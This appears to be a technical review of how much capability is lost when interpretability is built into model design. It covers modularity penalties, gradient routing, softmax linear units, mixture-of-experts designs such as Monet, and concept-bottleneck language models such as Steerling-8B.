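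Gradient descent alone often gets stuck with important neurons in the wrong places, so every 200 steps BIMT tries swapping the most important neurons with others in the same layer, together with all their connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it can shorten the connections.

| Task | Ordinary training | BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
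| Three formulas with shared terms (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A formula inside another (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The network makes a third more errors on the digits, and its loss on the nested formula is about 11 times higher. Liu and colleagues call this drop in performance modest, which is true only in absolute terms.

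For the formulas, the modules match functions well. When two unrelated formulas use different inputs, the network splits into two separate parts, one for each formula. When three formulas share the terms $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$, one layer has exactly three active neurons, one for each term.

The result is less tidy for addition modulo 59, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. BIMT produced three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think the modules vote on the answer, rather than each carrying out a separate step of the calculation. The arrangement also depends on chance, since changing the starting weights by about one part in a million produced a noticeably different network, though still one with a tree-like structure.

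All of these networks are tiny. The only transformer in the study has two layers and represents each token with 32 numbers, and every experiment ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours. People find the modules by looking at a drawing of the network, which wouldn't work for a large model. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions from rewards, and proposes ways to extract the modules and work out what they do.

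### Penalising connections between blocks

Clusterability losses leave out the geometry and penalise weights that connect different blocks of units. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used an early version on small fully connected networks, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Cope and Schoots reported in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024) that a similar penalty gave an image classifier separate, smaller circuits for different labels. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations had been wrong and that the techniques did not scale well.

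The corrected results are in a new paper by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They define clusterability as the share of a layer's squared weights that stays inside the blocks:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same block}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda C.$$

If both weights inside the blocks are 3 and both weights between them are 1, then $C = 18/20 = 0.9$. With $k$ equal blocks and random weights, $C$ is about $1/k$. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two blocks that an algorithm found had a $C$ of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, so ordinary training had barely separated the blocks.

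Golechha and colleagues trained with four blocks of equal size and assigned units to them arbitrarily, since starting from better blocks made no lasting difference. They tried the penalty on small image classifiers, on a one-layer transformer, and in fine-tuning the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma (about a billion parameters). The one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate blocks. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall, although the Gemma fine-tuned with the penalty did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary one.

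The modular CIFAR-10 classifier did have smaller circuits. On average, the circuit for a label contained 61% more parameters in the ordinary network. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, too few to explain the difference, so the computation must have changed elsewhere too. Because the pruning method was slow, circuit size was measured only in simple image classifiers.

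The separation did not give the blocks clearer roles. In the modular CIFAR-10 classifier, one block could recognise trucks by itself, and the network failed on trucks without it, but blocks in the ordinary network also specialised in particular labels. In Gemma, neither version's blocks specialised in any category of chemistry question. In GPT-2, the separation made single blocks less useful. With only one block switched on in a middle layer, the modular model got about 80% of its predictions wrong, considerably more than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues say that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that the penalty may work at the wrong level of detail, so a different penalty might do better.

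There is also a theoretical reason to expect larger models to lose capability when their layers are divided into separate blocks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for superposition grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. Golechha and colleagues point out that dividing the layer into blocks sharply reduces this number. By the bound they use, 400 units have room for at least 268,000 directions if moderate overlap is acceptable, while four separate blocks of 100 have room for only about 90 in total. The calculation assumes that each feature stays within a single block, and the bound is loose, so the exact numbers are not reliable. But strict separation could harm a model that relies on superposition much more than a small classifier with spare capacity.

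So far, researchers have shown that structural modularity helps people understand toy networks that solve problems whose parts are already known. They have also built modular language models, but have not shown that the modularity makes these models easier to understand.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

Gradient routing lets the developer choose what each module does, which the penalties above leave to training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to block part of the error signal that passes backwards through the network during training, with the blocked part depending on the data. For instance, a developer could let text about biology update only a chosen set of weights. Predictions still use the whole network, so the finished model has the usual structure and runs at the usual speed.

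Modular structure is mainly useful for removing knowledge from a model. If most of a model's knowledge of biology sits in known weights, the developer can delete those weights and keep the rest. The developer could instead filter biology out of the training data, but labels are never perfect, so some of the relevant text gets through.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces an improved version, selective gradient masking, and compares it with two filters. The weak filter removes only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on other topics, selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. Unlabelled biology text also mainly updated the designated weights. A plausible reason is that once those weights hold some biology, the model uses them to predict further biology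 text, so training on that text mainly updates them.

This establishes in advance where certain knowledge is in the network. That is enough to delete the knowledge but not to explain how the model uses it, and the designated weights are no easier to read than any others.

The comparison with filtering also doesn't measure how much capability gradient masking loses, because a filtered model has already lost some relative to an ordinary one. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) does compare gradient masking with a standard model, and the results are much worse. The experiment let text repeated in the training data update only one group of neurons, and all other text update only the rest, so that memorised passages would be confined to neurons that could later be deleted. The masked model performed worse than the standard one even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the memorisation neurons also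 hurt performance on new text more as training went on, so the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

Gradient routing probably reduces capability least for topics that share little with everything else the model has to learn. Biology has its own vocabulary and facts, but a repeated passage uses the same grammar and common words as any other text. If two groups of neurons have to learn the same language from separate data, some duplication or dependence between them is hard to avoid.

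## What do architectures built for single-meaning units cost?

While gradient routing only controls where a network stores knowledge, other designs change the units and are meant to make each one monosemantic. Most of these designs reportedly lose little or no capability, which is surprising because superposition lets a network do the same work with far fewer units. In one early design, the loss disappeared only after a change that probably reintroduced superposition.

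### Making units compete

The MLP blocks of a transformer apply an activation function to each unit separately. A common choice is GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and shrinks most negative values to almost nothing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

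Since softmax weights add up to one, giving more weight to units with larger inputs leaves less for the others. If one of four units has an input of 4 and the others have 0, the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). An equally strong signal spread over all four units, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original strength. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it has a unit to itself.

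With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. If both kinds train on the same number of tokens, matching an ordinary model takes about 1.4 to 2 times as much compute.

Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step after the activation function, and the loss of capability disappeared. They trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Each performed like an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger, a difference of about 0.01 nats in most cases. Training slowed by less than 1%.

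Some of the researchers examined 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent a minute or two per unit, reading passages in which it was highly active, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60% with the new architecture. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 units from each version, the standard error of that difference is also about nine points, so the largest model may not have improved at all.

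The normalisation step also weakens the constraint. It ignores the overall scale of its input, so

$$\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x}),$$

where LN is the normalisation. The sum that makes the units compete cancels out. If one unit is strongly active, it still dominates the layer. If none is, the normalisation amplifies faint signals spread over many units. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the models store many features this way. The raters would have missed them, because they looked at the values before normalisation, where these signals are very small.

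An informal check supported this. One unit seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and one of the researchers sorted about a thousand of its responses by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak responses, unrelated words were much more common after normalisation than before it. The sorting was not blind, but the difference was large. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that a unit's strongest responses are a poor guide to whether it has a single meaning, especially in a model designed to make those responses look clean.

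The multiplier of 1.4 to 2 is probably a better estimate of this constraint's effect on capability than the near-zero figure, because it comes from the version where the suppression worked. But the blinded ratings don't cover that version, so nobody knows how many of its units were interpretable.

### Codes, senses and products

Codebook features, introduced by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, replace each hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list of codes. Gao and colleagues explain in their survey of interpretable designs that training combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for approximating the hidden states badly, so people don't have to label concepts. Researchers can read the finished model by listing the codes active at each position.

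Codebook features limit how much information can pass through a layer. If each state is the plain sum of 8 codes from a list of 10,000, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ possible sums, or 91 bits. An ordinary state of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, though a network surely uses much less. According to the survey, codebook features have been tested only on fairly small language models and a few tasks, so their effect on capability in larger models is unknown.

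Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, give every word in the vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors*. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far:

$$y = \mathrm{Unembed}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $v_i$ is a sense vector, $\alpha_i(x)$ is its weight in the current context, and Unembed turns the sum into a score for each possible next word. Because a sense vector never changes with context, a person can look up which words it promotes, or edit it to change the model's behaviour wherever that sense appears. Hewitt and colleagues needed 170 million parameters, about 37% more, to match the loss of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. An ordinary transformer still computes the weights, so reading the sum does not show why a sense matters in a particular sentence. Gao and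 colleagues add that a sum of fixed vectors may be too simple where the senses of several words interact.

Bilinear layers make a network's arithmetic easier to analyse without requiring units to have single meanings. Many current language models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of values together after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer omits the activation function and computes $(Wx) \odot (Vx)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Any output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and standard linear algebra rewrites it as

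$$y = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(u_r \cdot x)^2.$$

Each $u_r$ is a direction in the input, and $\lambda_r$ is how strongly that direction raises or lowers the output. For example, $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues proposed using these directions to interpret such layers. Their analysis requires only the weights, whereas most methods require running the network on examples.

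A bilinear layer has as many weights as a gated layer of the same shape, so the only capability it gives up is what the missing activation function would have contributed. It can still be hard to interpret, because a direction can mix several features and the formulas grow quickly with depth. Ignoring attention and normalisation, ten bilinear layers in a row compute polynomials of degree up to 1,024, which nobody could read as a whole.

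Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace each weight with a curve that a person can plot. The survey cites evidence that they need much more computation than ordinary networks, train less stably and perform worse as they grow.

### Does routing reduce superposition?

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to reduce superposition. In place of one large MLP block, a layer has $N$ smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run:

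$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_i$ is the weight given to expert $E_i$. Skipping the inactive experts should weaken the pressure for features to share units.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared an ordinary toy model with mixture-of-experts versions on compressing and reconstructing 100 features. The ordinary model had 20 hidden units. The expert models divided 20 units among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used a fifth to a quarter of the experts on each input. When features were rare, the ordinary model packed several into each dimension, while the expert models stayed closer to one feature per dimension. Models with more experts had less superposition. Features assigned to different experts could not interfere with each other.

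The paper's abstract suggests that this need not reduce performance, but its appendix shows that the ordinary model had a lower reconstruction loss at every level of feature rarity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap shrank as the number of experts grew. These models had the same total number of parameters, so the expert models did much less arithmetic per input. In another experiment, the average loss fell when Chaudhari and colleagues added experts while keeping the active part of the model the same size. Routing therefore reduced capability for a given number of stored parameters, but not for a given amount of arithmetic.

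Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features hardly interfere with each other, so a feature could still be spread over several units. They also describe a model with no superposition, which has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts.

### Are ordinary experts already readable?

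Many developers already use mixtures of experts because these models are more capable for the same amount of computation. If the experts are also easier to interpret, those developers gain interpretability without giving up any capability.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for single-meaning units in 12 existing language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, from the activity of only a few units. If a single unit is enough to detect a concept, that unit responds to it fairly cleanly. For many concepts, one unit in the best expert was a nearly perfect detector, while single units in dense models often did poorly. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Models that activate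 a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts on each token, had cleaner units than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

However, the method favours expert models. Herbst and colleagues report the best result for each concept across all layers, and in expert models across all experts too, so expert models have many more chances to produce a good result by luck. They test an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. If the router uses 6% of experts, an average expert receives about 300 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept, and a quarter of those, about 75, are used for testing. Sparser routing usually means more experts and fewer tokens for each, so selecting the best result could also produce part of the trend with sparsity. Selection is less likely to explain the whole gap, since single units in dense models failed on some concepts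 in every layer.

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most and wrote a one-sentence label for that expert. The model then used the label to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the names of chemicals, more often than broad subjects like biology.

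Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels describe what experts do by having Gemini write new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word, then checking the sentences by hand. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The control is more informative, because the router did not choose the expert in 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

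*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes instead that an expert handles a collection of narrow features that may be unrelated. Explanations based on this idea predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with about 65% higher detection accuracy than earlier methods based on which tokens an expert receives. The two findings are compatible if a label captures an expert's most prominent function and misses the rest. Labels based on the strongest activity would tend to do that, as the ratings of softmax linear units did. Lasy and colleagues needed a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc tool, to find the features, so ordinary routing had not made them directly readable.

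Ordinary mixture-of-experts models therefore probably offer cleaner units without extra computation, but not experts with single meanings. They do need more memory. OLMoE, for example, stores 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token, which its developers accepted for the sake of efficiency.

### Experts designed to be read

MoE-X, the design in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), builds on the observation that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide MLP block in which most units are zero. If 8 of 64 experts are active and each expert has 1,000 units, for example, at least 56,000 of the block's 64,000 units are zero. MoE-X uses ReLUs to set more units to zero within each active expert, and its router favours experts that are likely to have few active units.

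*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* tested the design on chess and on language. In chess, a program can calculate the true state of the board, so the researchers could check the units against it without relying on anyone's judgement. The paper reports that the language model had a better perplexity (a measure derived from loss) than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than approaches based on sparse autoencoders. GPT-2 is a dense model, though, and an ordinary mixture of experts might beat it by more. The efficiency gained from routing could hide a loss caused by the ReLUs and the modified router.

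Other designs aim for one expert per concept, which takes a huge number of experts. Storing them separately would use too much memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, calculate that a million experts with one hidden unit each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model of moderate width. Monet instead assembles experts from parts. In the simpler of its two versions, the horizontal one, each layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and expert $(i,j)$ combines one of each:

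$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j.$$

Here $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the first half, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to the second, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Pairing every first half with every second half gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts. The vertical version divides each expert's hidden units and outputs into a left and a right half.

Park and colleagues trained both versions and ordinary models on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

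| Parameters, ordinary / Monet | Ordinary | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 49.2% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 51.8% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 56.7% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

The better version lost 0.7 to 1.7 points despite having slightly more parameters. Interpolating between the ordinary models puts the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet level with an ordinary model of about 1.1 billion parameters, and the 4.1-billion-parameter Monet level with one of about 2.6 billion. Since all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, this suggests a compute multiplier of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. The estimate is approximate because benchmark averages are noisy, but it is far below the multiplier for weight-sparse models.

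Monet doesn't get the usual efficiency of a mixture of experts. It has so many experts that choosing and running only a few is awkward on real hardware, so it computes all the expert halves and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model does about 8% more arithmetic than the ordinary model it is compared with. The increase would be 29% if each group of four layers didn't share routing decisions.

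The evidence that Monet's experts have single meanings is weaker than the evidence on its capability. Park and colleagues show selected examples, including one expert that responds to American states and another that responds to the "Bay" in "Bayesian". They label a third "Bay Areas", but many of its strongest responses are to the word "Water" in the names of water authorities, including ones in Florida and Portland. They also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to cartilage, it described a thin, protective membrane. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of these descriptions.

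Their quantitative evidence comes from deleting experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other, then removed each subject's experts in turn. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points on that subject and mostly changed by less than two points on the others. The larger drops are substantial because the model scored only about 35% on this multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. The separation was clearer in a version trained on code. Deleting its Python experts cut the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other languages.

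These deletions involved tens of thousands of experts, including 39,551 for biology alone, counted over six groups of layers. The results show that knowledge of a subject is concentrated in a known part of the model, as with gradient routing, but they don't show that any one expert has a single meaning. Monet's experts are also difficult to separate completely because each expert shares each of its halves with 511 others, so training cannot adjust one expert without affecting those others.

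Mixture of Decoders (2025) also uses shared parameters to create a very large number of small experts, but it replaces MLP blocks in an already trained model. This avoids pretraining a new model, and the capability lost depends on how accurately the new layers reproduce the old ones. The method is a compromise between designing a model for analysis and analysing a finished one. The modified model actually runs the new layers, but they can still differ from the originals.

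None of these designs has been compared with the others on the same data and compute, and the apparent loss in capability can depend on which ordinary model is used as the baseline. Park and colleagues list a score for OLMoE after 100 billion training tokens, the same number as Monet. Without worked examples in the prompt, OLMoE averaged 50.2% on the eight benchmarks, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet averaged 47.8%, and the ordinary dense model of similar size averaged 48.4%. Monet therefore trails the dense model by 0.6 points and OLMoE, which uses about as many parameters per token, by 2.4 points. OLMoE trained on different text and stores almost five times as many parameters, so the larger gap isn't purely the result of making experts readable. But a developer with enough memory for an ordinary mixture of experts would give up more by choosing Monet than the comparison with a dense model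 suggests.

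## What does it cost to route a language model's predictions through named concepts?

In the designs above, training determines what each unit or expert stands for, and people try to find out afterwards. A developer can instead choose the concepts first, label examples of them, and make the model predict through those labels. Image classifiers can do this with little loss of accuracy if the concepts are well chosen. The evidence for general language models comes mainly from Steerling-8B, whose weights Guide Labs released in February 2026. It scores about 10 points below the ordinary model closest to it in design, but much of that gap may have other causes. Named concepts also seem to account for only a small part of what it computes.

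### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues set out the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A network first predicts a list of concepts that people have defined, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The second step is often just a weighted sum. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and it usually combines two losses:

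$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}.$$

The first penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concepts, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the example of a network that looks for signs such as streaks in a picture of a skin lesion and then predicts whether the patient has melanoma. Suppose the network checks for streaks, an irregular border and several colours, and computes the log-odds of melanoma as

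$$-3 + 2.5\,c_{\text{streaks}} + 1.5\,c_{\text{border}} + 1.0\,c_{\text{colours}}$$

The weights in this example are invented. For one picture, the network gives the three signs probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The sum is −0.6, so the predicted probability of melanoma is 35%. If a doctor sees streaks that the network missed, she can change the 0.1 to 1, which raises the sum to 1.65 and the probability to 84%. She couldn't enter this correction in an ordinary classifier.

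Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on their tasks. This is plausible when experts already know what the answer depends on, because they can list those factors as concepts. If the answer depends on something nobody listed, the bottleneck should discard it and the model should lose accuracy.

### When a value carries more than its name

In practice, the missing information can still reach the second step. If lesion size also matters but isn't on the list, the network could learn to give streaks a probability of 0.9 in large lesions and 0.8 in small ones. Both values still mean "streaks present", so the concept loss stays low, and the second step can learn to respond to the difference. This is called *leakage*. It raises accuracy, but the explanation attributes to streaks an effect that is partly due to size. A doctor who enters 1 for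 streaks also unknowingly erases the information about size.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual design of these models, in which the network computes each concept's probability from a separate internal value. Training rewards the network for encoding the concept in that value, but doesn't stop it from encoding other information there too.

One remedy is to train the two steps separately, which *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares with joint training. The second step then learns from the true concept labels, so it can't learn a code hidden in the predicted ones. But it also can't use information outside the list of concepts.

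Even when a model correctly predicts a concept such as wing colour, its prediction may not depend on the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to examine what the learned concepts responded to, and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Another way to recover accuracy is to add an unnamed channel beside the concepts. This is more transparent than leakage, because people can see how much passes through the channel. However, as Koh and colleagues point out, nobody can change a single concept in isolation. After the doctor corrects the entry for streaks, the unnamed channel still uses the picture and may keep pushing the prediction towards the old diagnosis.

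### Labelling a trillion tokens

Early concept bottlenecks for language handled narrow tasks. Chung-En Sun and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck large language models in 2025, used ChatGPT to define concepts for classifying film reviews, business reviews and news stories. A news classifier needs only enough concepts to separate topics such as sport and business. A general language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step, on any subject, so it needs many more concepts and labelled examples of each.

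Madsen and colleagues found no suitable library, so they built one for Steerling-8B in three stages:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters read 44 million short passages and wrote descriptive tags for each, about 14 million distinct tags in all.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Adding some labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related topics gave 33,732 concepts.
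3. They trained a much smaller model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, to assign these concepts to text. It labelled 11 billion passages containing about 1.5 trillion tokens.

A language model rated the small model's final concept labels as less relevant than those assigned through the original tags, with averages of 2.94 and 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team counted any score of 2 or higher as a success, which required only that the concept be minimally present.

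To test whether people recognise the concepts, nine annotators saw lists of the words most strongly associated with 100 of them. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. This suggests the library's names are good when the concept is recognisable. But the annotators judged words from the labelled text, so their ratings don't show what the trained model's concept values respond to.

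Labelling adds to the compute this design needs, since an ordinary model doesn't require it. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with 0.6 billion parameters takes roughly $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. That is 2.4% of the $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ used to train Steerling-8B. Reading the 44 million passages with the larger model adds about half a percentage point, plus whatever the instructions, replies and quality checks required. A reasonable guess for the total is therefore a few per cent of the training compute, and other models can reuse the labels. The engineering work is harder to estimate, and a subject or language that the library covers badly would need more of it.

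### Splitting an output score

In an ordinary language model, the last layer of the transformer produces a list of numbers $h$ for each position. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a vector $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get that token's score. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of vectors belonging to the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model forms for itself during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

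$$\text{score}_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the score for "rent" is 9.4, made up of 2.1 from named concepts, 6.4 from unknown ones and 0.9 from the residual. Of the 2.1, 1.6 might come from tenant–landlord relations and 0.5 from the other named concepts. Removing the tenant–landlord term at this point would lower the score by exactly 1.6.

The three parts add up to $h$ exactly because the residual is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, and they would do so even if the concepts were random. An explanation is useful only if the named part is large and the names are right.

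The finished concept layer doesn't restrict what the model can express, because its three parts together restore the original $h$. Any loss of capability must come from training, which pushes the model to predict the labels, keep named and unknown concepts separate, and rely little on the residual. Training sometimes switches off the residual to reduce this reliance.

Removing the residual does restrict the model. In the developers' test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. Guessing would score 0.25. One likely reason for the gap is that the team compressed the vectors of the unknown concepts to save memory, which confines $\hat{u}$ to 256 independent directions, while the residual can use all 2,304 that $h$ has in that model.

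Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version without a residual in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They reported that forcing every prediction through named and unknown concepts reduced performance by only a modest, constant amount. The later trial contradicts that for the compressed design. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That model was trained partly without its residual, so the residual may contain little information that those benchmarks require.

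To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during the main training run, as in separate training, and let the model use its own predictions the rest of the time. When they phased the replacement out completely in a small trial, capability didn't measurably change, but the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept replacing half the predictions. The final model scores 3.77, just short of the level at which the words a concept promotes "mostly represent" its name. None of the team's four metrics directly tests whether the concept values also carry hidden information.

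### Against other open models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The table shows scores for two of these, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), along with the average of all seven and, in the last column, the average without GSM8K. Scores are percentages, and the compute figures come from the developers.

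| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
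| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The developers say Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times more compute. This is roughly right, since the six other models average 57.8% and Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points, or 11%, below that. But Llama 2 and DeepSeek lower that average. The other four average 62.4%, which is 10.8 points higher than Steerling-8B.

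Steerling-8B leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek when GSM8K is included but falls behind both when it is left out. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% after the main training run to 44.4% after a further 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code, so the lead probably reflects the choice of data.

The compute figures also seem to favor Steerling-8B. Ismail and colleagues approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, only 1.1 times the total for Steerling-8B. For Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 9.5 times Steerling-8B's total.

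LLaDA 8B is the closest match in design, since both are *masked diffusion* models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. LLaDA scores 10.2 points higher on average and almost 20 points higher on MMLU. After both models had further training to follow instructions, LLaDA led by 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks, with 54.7% against 33.6%.

Those gaps are still a poor measure of how much the named concepts hurt performance. The two models were trained on different text, and LLaDA used more compute. Steerling-8B's training also had problems unrelated to concepts. The main run hid more and more of the text as it went on, until the model had too little context to learn from. Its MMLU score peaked around the midpoint and ended at 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Extra training recovered much of this loss, but a better first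 run might have led to higher scores. The other models' scores also come from several reports. OLMo 2 scores 79.8% on a science test on which the remaining models score between 45.9% and 53.2%, which suggests that some reports used different test formats.

The developers trained matched pairs of models with and without the concept layer, but only at smaller sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model has no counterpart without the layer, so the layer's effect on capability at that size is unknown.

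Part of the drawback may come from the diffusion design itself, which the team chose partly for interpretability. A model trained with hidden tokens has learned to handle missing words, so researchers can measure how much a prompt word matters by comparing it with a blank. But generating text this way can take far more arithmetic. In the tests after instruction training, the model filled blocks of 64 positions, settling one token per pass. Each pass processed all 64 positions, whereas an ordinary model that stores its earlier results processes only one new position per token. The time needn't grow in proportion, because a chip serving a single user can process 64 positions almost as quickly as one. Diffusion models can also settle several tokens per pass if some loss of quality is acceptable.

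### How much of a prediction has a name?

The developers' main evidence that the model uses its concepts is a *concept contribution* of 0.876. For each prediction they take the size of the three parts of the score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and compute

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}.$$

In the "rent" example this is 8.5 out of 9.4, or about 90%, but the named concepts supply only 2.1, or 22%. The published figure also combines named concepts with three times as many unnamed ones, and the developers don't give a separate figure for the named ones.

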